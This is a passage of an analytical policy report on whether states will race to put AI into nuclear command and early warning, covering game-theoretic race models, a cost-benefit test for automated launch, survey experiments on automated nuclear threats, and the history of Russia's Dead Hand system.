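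But the payoffs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on what a state gains by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be at least 50% confident that the other would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each state would race however much it trusted the other.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise a prisoner's dilemma over AGI in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers, and racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the winner would get a decisive lead. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but this is true only in a narrow sense. With the revised numbers, racing is exactly as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so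 a state with any doubt about its rival's restraint should still race. Their case also depends on the extra benefits of cooperation they go on to describe, such as joint work on safety techniques.

Repetition may help the sides cooperate. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that a prisoner's dilemma played many times can become like a stag hunt, because a side that cheats now can expect retaliation later. It adds that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt. But each side still needs to know what the other is doing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop, and when they can't observe each other well, the result is a war of attrition.

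Nuclear AI probably involves both stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas. A state that let software order a launch would gain little from being the only one to do so, and an error could destroy the state, so this looks like a stag hunt. Tracking an enemy's submarines is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because the only state able to do it might gain a great deal, and a mistake would usually just mean losing track of the submarine.

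### What a first mover might gain

One possible advantage of being first is speed in a crisis. Software that shortened detection and assessment could leave a leader more of the 15 to 25 minutes available to decide how to respond to an intercontinental missile. But a leader who only wants time to think benefits equally whether or not the rival has similar software, so having it first adds nothing. Being faster than the rival matters mainly to a state that wants to strike before the other side can act. A rival that noticed this aim would have a reason to act earlier itself.

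A lead is more likely to matter in finding hidden forces. Bracken (2026) argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that AI, combined with drones, phone hacking and sensors in space, makes it possible to track targets that survive by moving or hiding, including submarines and many missiles. He compares this to car insurers that use a phone app to learn a customer's habits well enough to tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. A state that could track missile launchers this way might need its lead for only a few days if it used that time to carry out a disarming strike.

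The tracking system would have to be nearly perfect, however. Suppose the victim has eight submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 90% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all eight is only 43%, and a single survivor could still retaliate. Bracken himself thinks that no advantage of this kind lasts long, because others copy it or come up with something better. An imperfect tracking system may frighten its target more than it encourages an attack.

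A state might also hope to set norms, since early users of a technology can influence what others see as normal. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, find that China's AI policy emphasises governance frameworks and multilateral norm-setting, while the American plan is about winning a race. Neither government's plan addresses AI in nuclear command. Norm-setting seems the weakest of the possible advantages, because a state can propose rules for systems it hasn't built, and a secret warning program can't serve as a public example of good practice.

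### The case for waiting

Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that militaries gain from a technology more often by integrating it into their training, doctrine and routines than by inventing it. Integration takes years, so the pace of AI matters less than the pace at which armed forces can absorb it. Perry World House made this argument to show that agreements reached now would not quickly go out of date, but if it is right, most of the first-mover advantages described above would also be smaller. A state that gets a better model six months before its rival gains little if both need five years to learn how to use it.

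Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe's work on earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which suggests that a lead in AI is unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. Katzke and Futerman likewise expect that if AI improves gradually, other states will keep rough military parity by developing and adopting it themselves.

Slow absorption could also favour the first mover, though. If it takes years to train officers and rewrite procedures, a state that starts early gains a lead that its rival can't steal. A military can also install software long before it has learned to use it well. Hays found that deployment of AI in American warning systems was outpacing work on the problems it causes, so slow absorption doesn't guarantee slow deployment. Crews might just spend longer relying on a system they don't understand.

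Rivals can copy some advantages much faster than others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe that AI companies can't currently stop a determined state from stealing their models, and that competitors can also train a model on the outputs of a better one. This makes a lead in language models hard to keep. A copied missile classifier is less useful to a rival, because it depends on the original country's sensors and the data they collected.

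A state that waits can also learn from what goes wrong elsewhere. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that companies may deploy AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also wait too long in order to learn from a rival's deployment. Nuclear secrecy weakens the incentive to wait, because American engineers might never hear about a false alarm from a Chinese warning program, let alone learn what caused it.

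If a state deploys an AI system that doesn't work, officers might have to ignore it or run the old system alongside it, and a serious false alarm could start the war the system was meant to deter. A state that feels behind may deploy one anyway. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states racing for a risky technology. In that model, a lagging state waits until it has caught up if the rivalry is only moderately hostile or if the state isn't very capable. This is less reassuring about capable states that are bitter enemies. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier model by Stafford and colleagues, a wider gap between rivals raises the danger when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a wider gap always makes the race safer. These models therefore don't settle whether a weaker nuclear power will take more risks than one that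 is level with its rival.

### What American officials and engineers expect

The State Department sponsored a 2023 study by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, for which Wehsener and colleagues held interviews, panel discussions, workshops and a table-top exercise. Participants included senior people from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office, along with leading AI researchers. The study concluded that these activities "validated many well-established risks", among them "first mover advantage" and "race to the bottom" dynamics that could spread AI tools through nuclear forces.

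In the exercise, players advised a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. They soon began to worry that an adversary might skip reliability tests in the rush to get its AI running, and that its AI might be more biased than their own. Some thought that sharing test methods would make everyone safer, but that sharing too much would help the adversary improve its systems.

Other reactions point away from a race. Some players wanted to move money from AI research to conventional forces and nuclear delivery systems. Some suggested treating the AI systems as demonstrations and letting the adversary know they were still in development. Players convinced that being first would be decisive would be unlikely to propose either.

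"Validated" overstates what the study could establish. The participants were experts, but no expert has seen a race to put modern AI into nuclear command, and a table-top exercise can't show that being first would be an advantage. The designers also included a stage about matching and outcompeting an adversary, which would have encouraged participants to think in those terms. Participants spoke anonymously, so readers can't tell who raised the concern or how firmly they believed it.

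The biggest gap is the lack of Russian or Chinese views. The study describes a fear in Moscow that the first mover might gain overwhelming advantages, but it cites no Russian source for this. The exercise does show that well-informed Americans find the race plausible and expect their rivals to cut corners. That is useful evidence about American beliefs, which can affect what the United States builds.

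### Racing for an advantage that isn't there

A state acts on how large it thinks the gap with its rival is and what it thinks it would gain by winning. In a stag hunt, it will race if it is not confident enough that its rival will hold back, even if the rival fully intends to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing can be self-fulfilling, because a state that races may convince its opponent that restraint is hopeless.

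A little experimental evidence suggests that people react to their rivals more than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but added to the risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

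The researchers had predicted that players would behave more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice just after their opponent had made one. The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. The effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a nuclear war would hurt others too.

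A mistaken belief about Soviet missiles drove the United States to build up its own in the late 1950s. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to catch up, and by 1961, when it learned that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

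The same thing could happen with AI, even if being first brings no real advantage. One government only has to believe that it does, or that its rival thinks so. Correcting the mistake may not stop the race. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, which suggests that the false estimate was only part of the reason for the build-up, or that the programme was hard to stop once it had begun.

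## Why a state that fears a disarming strike might automate

A state whose leaders fear a disarming strike may automate parts of its nuclear forces because software that reacts faster can look like a way to survive, even if the state isn't trying to get ahead of anyone. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue that states unsure of their second strike are more likely to accept risky autonomy. Such a state might automate its early warning, keep nuclear-armed drones in the air for days at a time, let software choose targets, or move towards automatic launch. A state that is sure of its second strike gains little from reacting faster, so even a small risk of accidental war outweighs the benefit.

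A state that doubts its nuclear forces would survive a first strike has a reason to make the classifiers in its warning software more sensitive. They would usually miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms.

Horowitz (2026) has since repeated the argument, adding that automation bias may decline as people gain experience with AI but that the effect on stability will still depend mainly on second-strike capabilities. The same reasoning underlies the view, aired in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States doesn't. The argument from incentives is plausible, but the historical evidence is thin. The best-known example is Perimeter, the Soviet system for ensuring retaliation if the leadership was dead, and one case can't establish a pattern.

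### What feeds the fear

Precise conventional weapons are one source of worry, because an attacker that hesitates to start a nuclear war might still be willing to use them against silos and command posts. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Russian leaders fear that the United States could combine such weapons with missile defences to neutralise their nuclear forces. An attacker could also hit nuclear forces by accident, because some command systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that autonomous weapons could strike nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. It cites an Indian attack in the 2025 war with Pakistan as an example, though Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

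A state that expects to lose a conventional war also tends to rely more on its nuclear forces, as the United States did in the 1950s when the Soviet bloc had far more troops in Europe. AI could widen such gaps in conventional strength. Horowitz and colleagues quote two Russian strategists who wrote in 2009 that robotic systems might one day match the battlefield effect of nuclear weapons. Autonomous forces could also make a war move so fast that the losing side realises very late that it is losing. Leaders who fear this might automate launch procedures or give field commanders more authority in advance. But AI could also narrow the gap. Commercial companies develop most of it and it spreads quickly, so a weaker state might improve its conventional forces cheaply and depend less on nuclear weapons.

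Missile defence matters because a disarming strike would probably miss some of the victim's weapons, and the attacker would then have to shoot down any launched in return. Current American defences could stop only a small retaliation. The newsletter writer pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each warhead, it could engage only 11 warheads and would have about a 63% chance of stopping them all, assuming that misses were independent. One surviving submarine could carry many more than 11 warheads.

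Golden Dome, the missile-defence plan that President Trump announced in 2025, would go much further by putting interceptors in space. pimpale speculates that AI could eventually make about 100,000 of these affordable, a possibility that a rival planning its forces for the 2040s has to consider. The purpose of such defences is also open to interpretation. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, quoted in The New Republic, objected to an earlier American policy report that counted attack operations as part of missile defence, alongside interceptors and the hardening of likely targets. She regarded the attack operations as a first-strike capability. Even if American officials sincerely call a system defensive, Russian or Chinese planners can reasonably worry about how it would work after an American attack.

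A cyberattack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could prevent retaliation without destroying a single weapon. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes war games in which Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer gave some players a way to exploit a weakness in their opponent's NC3. The players included military officers, officials and academics from around the world, and many used it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that had such an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

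The attacker might not be the main rival. Johnson (2021) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* that AI will make it easier for a third party to interfere with warning systems and set two nuclear powers against each other. In 2016, a false news report that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons led Pakistan's defence minister to publicly remind Israel that Pakistan had them too. Automation is an odd remedy for this fear because it adds software that an intruder could attack and may remove the person who would question a strange result.

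### How far tracking has come

Tracking is the threat most closely tied to AI. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an attacker would simultaneously have to prevent the victim from launching on warning, find and destroy its submarines within minutes, and find and destroy any mobile launchers. China and Russia have mobile launchers, while the United States, Britain and France don't.

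Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that mobile missiles are becoming easier to find. They assumed that satellites would pass over the relevant roads every 24 minutes and that drones and other aircraft would help fill the gaps. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 16 kilometres in 24 minutes, and it can keep moving while the attacker's missile is in flight. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that AI would solve this problem, because the attacker would have to track every launcher despite decoys, concealment and jamming.

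The obstacles are greater for submarines. An attacker has to detect the submarine, identify it, follow it and bring a weapon within range, which can take hours or days. Cheap unmanned vessels could carry the sensors, but their range would be short, and those operating underwater would have to keep returning to base for power. Underwater vessels can also exchange only small amounts of data while submerged, and relays on the surface are easy to jam. Watching narrow passages would take fewer sensors, but Horowitz and colleagues point out that only Chinese and British submarines have to use such passages to reach their main targets, and China also has land-based missiles that can hit the same targets.

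Their assessment is from 2019, and AI has improved greatly since then. But many of the limits they describe come from batteries, distance and the behaviour of signals in seawater, which better data analysis doesn't change. AI might still weaken those limits by speeding up research on new sensors. A navy has to allow for this, because a submarine it orders today could be in service for decades.

Newer public evidence doesn't show a breakthrough in finding mobile missiles. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) reports that commercial satellites now provide detailed images every day, but that software still has trouble detecting nuclear facilities when a state hides the signs. Mobile launchers are probably harder to detect than these fixed facilities. Military systems may be better than any publicly known. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*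 (2020) found that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing spending on finding mobile missiles.

pimpale adds that Russia and China keep their launchers in garrison in peacetime, so an attacker who achieved complete surprise might not need to track them at all. This gives both states a reason to want faster warning, so that the launchers have time to leave. It is a much weaker reason to automate the launch itself.

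In an interview recorded in November 2025 (*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*), the two analysts conclude that AI probably won't make a successful disarming strike possible but could lead to arms races, riskier postures and dangerously short response times. Horowitz and colleagues expect a government that believes automation threatens its deterrent to raise alert levels or delegate launch authority, even if it is wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that such a government would have to take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously.

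### Weighing an attack against an accident

A simple inequality shows when a frightened state would find automation worthwhile. Let *d* be the amount by which automation lowers the yearly chance of an attack, and *A* the loss the state would suffer from that attack. Let *f* be the yearly chance that the automated system causes a mistaken launch, and *F* the cost of that mistake to the state. The state should automate, on its own reckoning, if:

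*d* × *A* > *f* × *F*

Suppose that *A* and *F* are equal, because a mistaken launch would bring full retaliation, and that *f* is 0.1%. One state thinks it has a 1% chance of being attacked each year and that automation would halve this. Its *d* is therefore 0.5%, five times *f*, so it automates. Another state has secure submarines and puts its yearly chance of being attacked at 0.02%. Halving that makes *d* 0.01%, a tenth of *f*, so it doesn't automate. The two states could reach these different decisions even if they had the same software, engineers and dislike of accidents.

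The value of *d* can never exceed the initial chance of attack, so a state with a secure second strike has little to gain from automation. For the same reason, a leader who badly overestimates the chance of attack will overestimate the benefit of automation by a similar proportion.

A state can't easily learn the true value of *f* either. By the same reasoning that applied to error-free trials, 30 years without a mistaken launch would show only that *f* was below about 10% a year. Showing that it was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years. Engineers would instead have to estimate *f* from the parts of the system. If a convincing false alarm occurs once every ten years and a separate check fails to stop 1% of them, *f* is 0.1%. But if one false alarm in ten has a cause that also defeats the check, *f* rises to about 1.1%, and the first state should no longer automate.

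Such a shared cause is hard to rule out when the alarm and the check are both trained models, because their workings are opaque. An engineer could trace which inputs they have in common if they were rule-based software, but two trained models might have learned the same misleading pattern, and nobody might find out until it appeared in real data. Officials who want the system can then choose a low value for *f*, and nobody can prove them wrong. Opponents can choose a high value, but a frightened leader may be less inclined to listen to them.

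The inequality also leaves out most of the people who would die. *F* is the loss to the state that launches by mistake, so the people its missiles kill count only to the extent that their government retaliates. In the table below, *A* and *F* are both 100, and the last row adds an equal loss for the country that the mistaken launch hits.

| State | *d* × *A* | *f* × *F* | Automate? |
|---|---|---|---|
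| Insecure (*d* = 0.5%, *f* = 0.1%) | 0.5 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Secure (*d* = 0.01%, *f* = 0.1%) | 0.01 | 0.1 | No |
| Insecure, with a hidden shared fault (*f* = 1.1%) | 0.5 | 1.1 | No |
| Slightly insecure (*d* = 0.15%, *f* = 0.1%) | 0.15 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Slightly insecure, counting the rival's losses | 0.15 | 0.2 | No |

Counting the rival's losses doesn't change the answer for the most insecure state. The answer would change only if the total loss were more than five times the state's own, which is possible if fallout and famine reach other countries.

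Suppose two slightly insecure states face each other. Each gains 0.05 a year from its own automation and loses 0.1 if the other automates, because the other's system might fire by mistake. If both automate, each ends up worse off by 0.05, yet each does better by automating whether or not the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and unlike the race model, it doesn't require either state to want a lead.

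These numbers are invented, and no government is likely to make the decision by multiplying them. The inequality also treats a mistaken launch and an attack as separate events, but automating may frighten a rival into attacking first, which would reduce *d* or even make it negative. A system that reassured its owner could instead lower the risk of a hasty launch, which former Soviet officers say was Perimeter's purpose.

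### Automation as a threat

A state might automate to make its threats more believable, as well as to survive an attack. A threat to start a nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state could instead threaten to create a risk of war that it did not fully control. He compared this to two mountain climbers tied together. One can't credibly threaten to jump, but he can move closer to the edge, where either of them might slip.

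Suppose a disputed territory is worth 1 to each side and each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. Nobody would believe a threat to choose war over the territory. But a leader could create a 2% risk of war that lasts until the other side gives in. If the other side holds out, each side faces an expected loss of 2, which is more than the territory is worth. So the gamble is worthwhile only if the chance that the other side gives in is above two-thirds. Both sides would like to seem less worried about the risk than they are, which is why Schelling saw these crises as contests of nerve.

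Schelling also discussed the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window should win, because only the other driver can now avoid the crash. An automated launch system might work in the same way. A computer doesn't take into account whether an action is suicidal unless someone has programmed it to, so a rival can't count on it to stop at the last moment.

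Automation would commit the state to launch if its rival crossed a line, but it would also add a risk of launching by mistake when the rival had not. Only the commitment gives the rival a clear reason to stay behind the line. The risk of a mistaken launch weakens that reason, because the rival could be struck even if it complied.

### Testing the threat on voters and politicians

In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the published version of their 2025 paper, Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find automated threats more convincing. They preregistered the experiments, recording their predictions before collecting the data. The participants were 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024.

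Members of the public read one of two versions of a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and MPs read both in random order. In both versions, Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. People make the launch decision in one version, while in the other Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

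In the first public sample, people who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crossed the line 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the threat under human control. They were also less willing to have NATO cross it, with 20% strongly opposed compared with 10.9%. Between 42% and 47% still supported crossing the line, depending on the version.

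For the second public sample, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin, along with the matching sentence in the other version. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable. The difference in willingness to cross the line was in the predicted direction but no longer statistically significant.

The MPs showed nearly the opposite pattern. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, so automation did not make the threat more believable. But their support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated (p ≈ 0.02), equivalent to 10 or 11 of the 117 MPs.

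| Effect of automating the threat | First public sample | Second public sample | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian nuclear use seems more likely | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No |
| Less willing to cross the line | Yes | Not significant | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Mistaken launch seems more likely | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No |

This doesn't fit well with the theory that automation works by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates for the automated system, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. They also suggest that MPs might find backing down easier to justify to voters if a machine was involved. Both explanations are reasonable, but the experiment didn't test either. The 2025 version reports that even in the first public sample, greater believability accounted for only a little over a quarter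 of the effect on willingness to cross the line.

The fear of accidents complicates the result further. In the first public sample, automation raised the perceived risk of nuclear use about as much when NATO obeyed as when it crossed the line, so on a strict calculation obeying became no more attractive. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a fear of accidents could still encourage people to give in, which makes sense if those people expected Russia to switch the system off after the crisis.

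The 2025 version also compares both threats with an ambiguous one, in which Putin warns NATO not to intervene but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. In the first public sample, 35% thought Russian nuclear use was more likely than not after the ambiguous threat, compared with 56% after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. Support for crossing the line was 54% after the ambiguous threat and 45% after an explicit one. For the MPs, the importance of automation depends on the measure. On a seven-point scale, their opposition to crossing the line was 0.39 points higher after the explicit threat under human control than after the ambiguous one, and automation added only 0.18 more. When the measure is simply whether MPs supported crossing the line, automation accounts for most of a 13-percentage-point fall in support. The ambiguous threat always came first, so the order could explain some of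 the difference between it and the others.

There were signs that explicit nuclear threats could backfire. After either explicit threat, members of the public saw Russia as more threatening, were more likely to favour a significant increase in military spending, and supported nuclear disarmament less than after the ambiguous threat. Automating the threat did not make any of these reactions significantly stronger, so the evidence of a backlash applies to explicit nuclear threats in general. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that concern about Russia was already so high after the threat under human control that it had little room to rise.

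In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) conclude that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but only the first public sample clearly showed both effects. Together, the experiments provide some evidence that automation could help a state coerce others, and weaker evidence about how it would do so. Answering a survey is also very different from deciding in a real crisis, when MPs would have advisers, allies and intelligence reports.

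The experiments are even less informative about a state that fears a disarming strike. In the scenario, Putin makes a threat to support an invasion, so people may doubt that he would carry it out. Few people doubt that a government would want to retaliate after a nuclear attack on its own territory, but it might no longer be able to. Surveying a rival's politicians cannot establish whether it could.

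### Protecting retaliation without AI

A state can also deter a disarming strike without automating. It can bury its missiles and command posts more deeply, move its launchers around, send submarines to sea, or authorise officers to retaliate if they lose contact with the leadership. The inequality should therefore count only the protection that automation would add to these steps. If submarines had already cut the yearly chance of attack from 1% to 0.02%, automation could reduce it by at most another 0.02 percentage points, well below an *f* of 0.1%.

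Building more launchers can also help. If each has an independent 10% chance of surviving an attack, a state with 10 launchers has a 65% chance that at least one survives, and a state with 50 has a chance of over 99%. FPRI warns that better tracking can lead to an arms race in this way. Building more launchers is still less likely than automated launch to start a war by mistake.

A state can also automate the delivery of an order without automating the decision. Horowitz and colleagues describe an American system from 1968 that needed a person to start it, but could then keep transmitting the launch message even if an attack destroyed the command centres. Such a system helps a state retaliate if it loses communications, but not if its leader dies before giving the order.

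Pre-delegation, or giving officers the authority to launch in advance, deals with that problem. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan pre-delegated authority for various circumstances. An officer with this authority might misuse it, but can also refuse to launch when the evidence looks wrong, and can consider factors that nobody thought to program.

These alternatives are not equally available to all states. Submarines are expensive and take years to build, and dispersing launchers in a crisis can look like preparation for an attack. Pre-delegation costs little, but a ruler who fears a coup may not want to give officers the power to fire nuclear weapons. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that such a ruler might prefer automation because a few trusted people could control it. The states most tempted to automate may therefore be those that fear their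 enemies and also distrust their own armed forces. Even in the United States, which has good alternatives, some people advocate an automated system. Lowther and McGiffin called for an American "dead hand" in a 2019 article and have since argued that the country needs one more than ever.

An automated threat also has to be credible to deter a rival, who can't see whether a computer has the authority to launch. Horowitz and colleagues compare secret automation to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window. The state could demonstrate the system, but a convincing demonstration might teach the rival how to fool it. The rival would also know that the state had good reason to keep a hidden way of switching the system off.

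Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a threat can work as long as the rival thinks the system might be on. This is fair, but doubt still reduces the benefit. If the rival thought there was a one-in-five chance that the system was on, and the deterrent effect shrank in proportion, *d* would fall from 0.5% to 0.1%. The state would then gain nothing overall, because the chance of a mistaken launch doesn't depend on whether the rival believes the system is on.

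## Russia: automated retaliation, early warning and new delivery systems

Russia inherited Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand", the most famous attempt to automate nuclear retaliation, from the Soviet Union. Popular accounts describe a machine that would fire the country's missiles by itself once its leaders were dead. The people who designed and ran the system disagree about whether such a machine ever existed.

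### How the Dead Hand works

Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, separates two things that most writers merge. The Dead Hand is the whole Soviet procedure for retaliating after an attack has killed the leaders or cut them off. Perimeter is one communications link within that procedure, a set of rockets that broadcast the launch order when other links are down. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in an earlier book by Podvig, pieces the procedure together from a few unclassified sources:

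1. The supreme commander (today, the Russian president) issues a "preliminary command", either after a missile warning or earlier in a crisis. This connects the parts of the command system so that a launch order can pass through it. Probably at the same time, he authorises the command posts to retaliate without him.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on national territory, using seismic shocks and other effects.
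3. Equipment checks whether the command posts have lost contact with the supreme commander.
4. If there have been explosions and contact is gone, officers in the central command post or a reserve one can order a launch with their own codes.
5. Command rockets take off and broadcast the order and the codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their crews.

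The last step is the most automated, but in this account officers have already made the decision by then. American intelligence watched the Soviet Union test that step on 13 November 1984. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), a radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a command rocket, which relayed it in flight to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan. The missile then left its silo and flew towards Kamchatka.

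Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and he described a much smaller role for the officers. In his account, the equipment itself detects the explosions and the break in communications, writes the launch order and sends it, while a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures". The 1984 test proved that the relay worked, but the General Staff had activated the station for an exercise, so the test couldn't reveal how much the team would decide in a war.

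### The automatic trigger

Two Soviet insiders gave an American interviewer, John Hines, sharply different answers about automated retaliation within a year of each other. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records that General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, described a working automatic system in December 1992. Light, radioactivity and blast pressure would trigger it without anyone needing to push a button. Asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he replied that the system was not switched on and that the leadership would activate it only in a crisis.

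The missile engineer Viktor Surikov said nine months later that he and his staff had designed this trigger. According to *Interview with Viktor M Surikov* (Hines, 1993), two of his superiors approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and it "was never realized". If Surikov was right, Korobushin, the main witness for the automatic trigger, had helped to stop it. Both records are summaries from notes rather than transcripts, so some of the contradiction may come from the note-taking.

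Other evidence mostly supports Surikov. The chapter in Podvig's book describes an early plan in which the leader would activate Perimeter in advance, and the rockets would launch unless someone sent a stop order within a set time. Planners dropped it because they feared nobody could stop the countdown. Podvig also cites an internal Soviet document whose author complained that the idea of an automatic mode was getting too little attention, but even this author wanted to switch to that mode only in a crisis. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) dates the document to 1985, so the idea still had supporters then, but the forces were not using it.

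It's harder to say how much the officers would add. In *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), the former Soviet colonel Valery Yarynich discussed what he would do alone in the bunker, with the sensors triggered and a checklist in front of him. "I cannot say if I would push the button," he said. Podvig doubts that it matters much whether an officer turns a key after seeing a red light or a wire carries the signal directly. He is probably right about this bunker, because an officer who has lost contact with everyone has little else to go on, although the officer could still refuse, unlike a circuit.

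Yarynich also told Thompson that Perimeter was meant to prevent a hasty launch. He had worked on such systems and had reason to describe them favorably. Perimeter would reassure a leader only if he trusted it more than he feared losing his missiles.

### The bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen

In September 2026, the Sunday Times, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Russian Dossier Center reported that Russia had greatly expanded a command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. According to The Insider's summary, their evidence came from satellite images and about 2.5 million procurement documents and other records. Contractors bought some 20,000 tonnes of steel, and in 2020 alone they used 361 kilometres of cable. The complex has at least 24 underground chambers, and its main and emergency exits are 2.5 kilometres apart.

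The journalists called this a revival of the Dead Hand. Podvig replied that nobody had ever deactivated it, and a unit history found by the Dossier Center supports him. Construction began in 1982 and has continued under Russian presidents. Podvig regards the site as one of several reserve command posts and does not think it paranoid to build one that can survive an attack. The American analyst Jeffrey Lewis, quoted by Yesina (2026) in the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, thinks the work reflects Russian concern about growing American capabilities. The two views are compatible, since a state has little reason to build a command post under a mountain unless it thinks it might be attacked.

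Retired and serving officers have written openly about the site. The Insider reports that retired Major General V. G. Khalin wrote in 2022 about work to put Perimeter's automation system there on experimental duty. A Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on full combat duty in 2023 after years of trial operation. In 2026 Khalin wrote that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

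Khalin has also written that the upgraded system can work in both "automated" and "automatic" mode. In Russian engineering usage, people remain part of an automated system but not of an automatic one. Podvig accepts the claim and says the capability existed in the 1980s too. His emphasis was different in 2006, when he wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'", though he was using the name only for the rockets. The evidence suggests that Russia could probably run the command post without a human decision, but no public source establishes that it has ever done so or plans to.

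Politicians have used the system's reputation more loosely. In the summer of 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with President Trump. Trump responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", according to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025). Meduza's *Kremlin spokesman says everyone should be extremely cautious with nuclear rhetoric* (2025) reported that the spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, then urged such caution and said President Putin's position was the definitive one. Medvedev's threat revealed nothing about how the system works and brought no visible concession.

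### The false alarm of 1983

Podvig worries more about the start of the sequence than about the bunker. At the start, officers assess a missile warning and the leader decides whether to issue the preliminary command. The Soviet satellite system Oko ("eye") had a serious failure at this stage in 1983.

*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes a troubled satellite programme. The first satellite went up in 1972, limited operations began in 1978, and the military put the system on combat duty in 1982. Of the first 13 satellites, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried a self-destruct charge that went off if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 blew up this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983.

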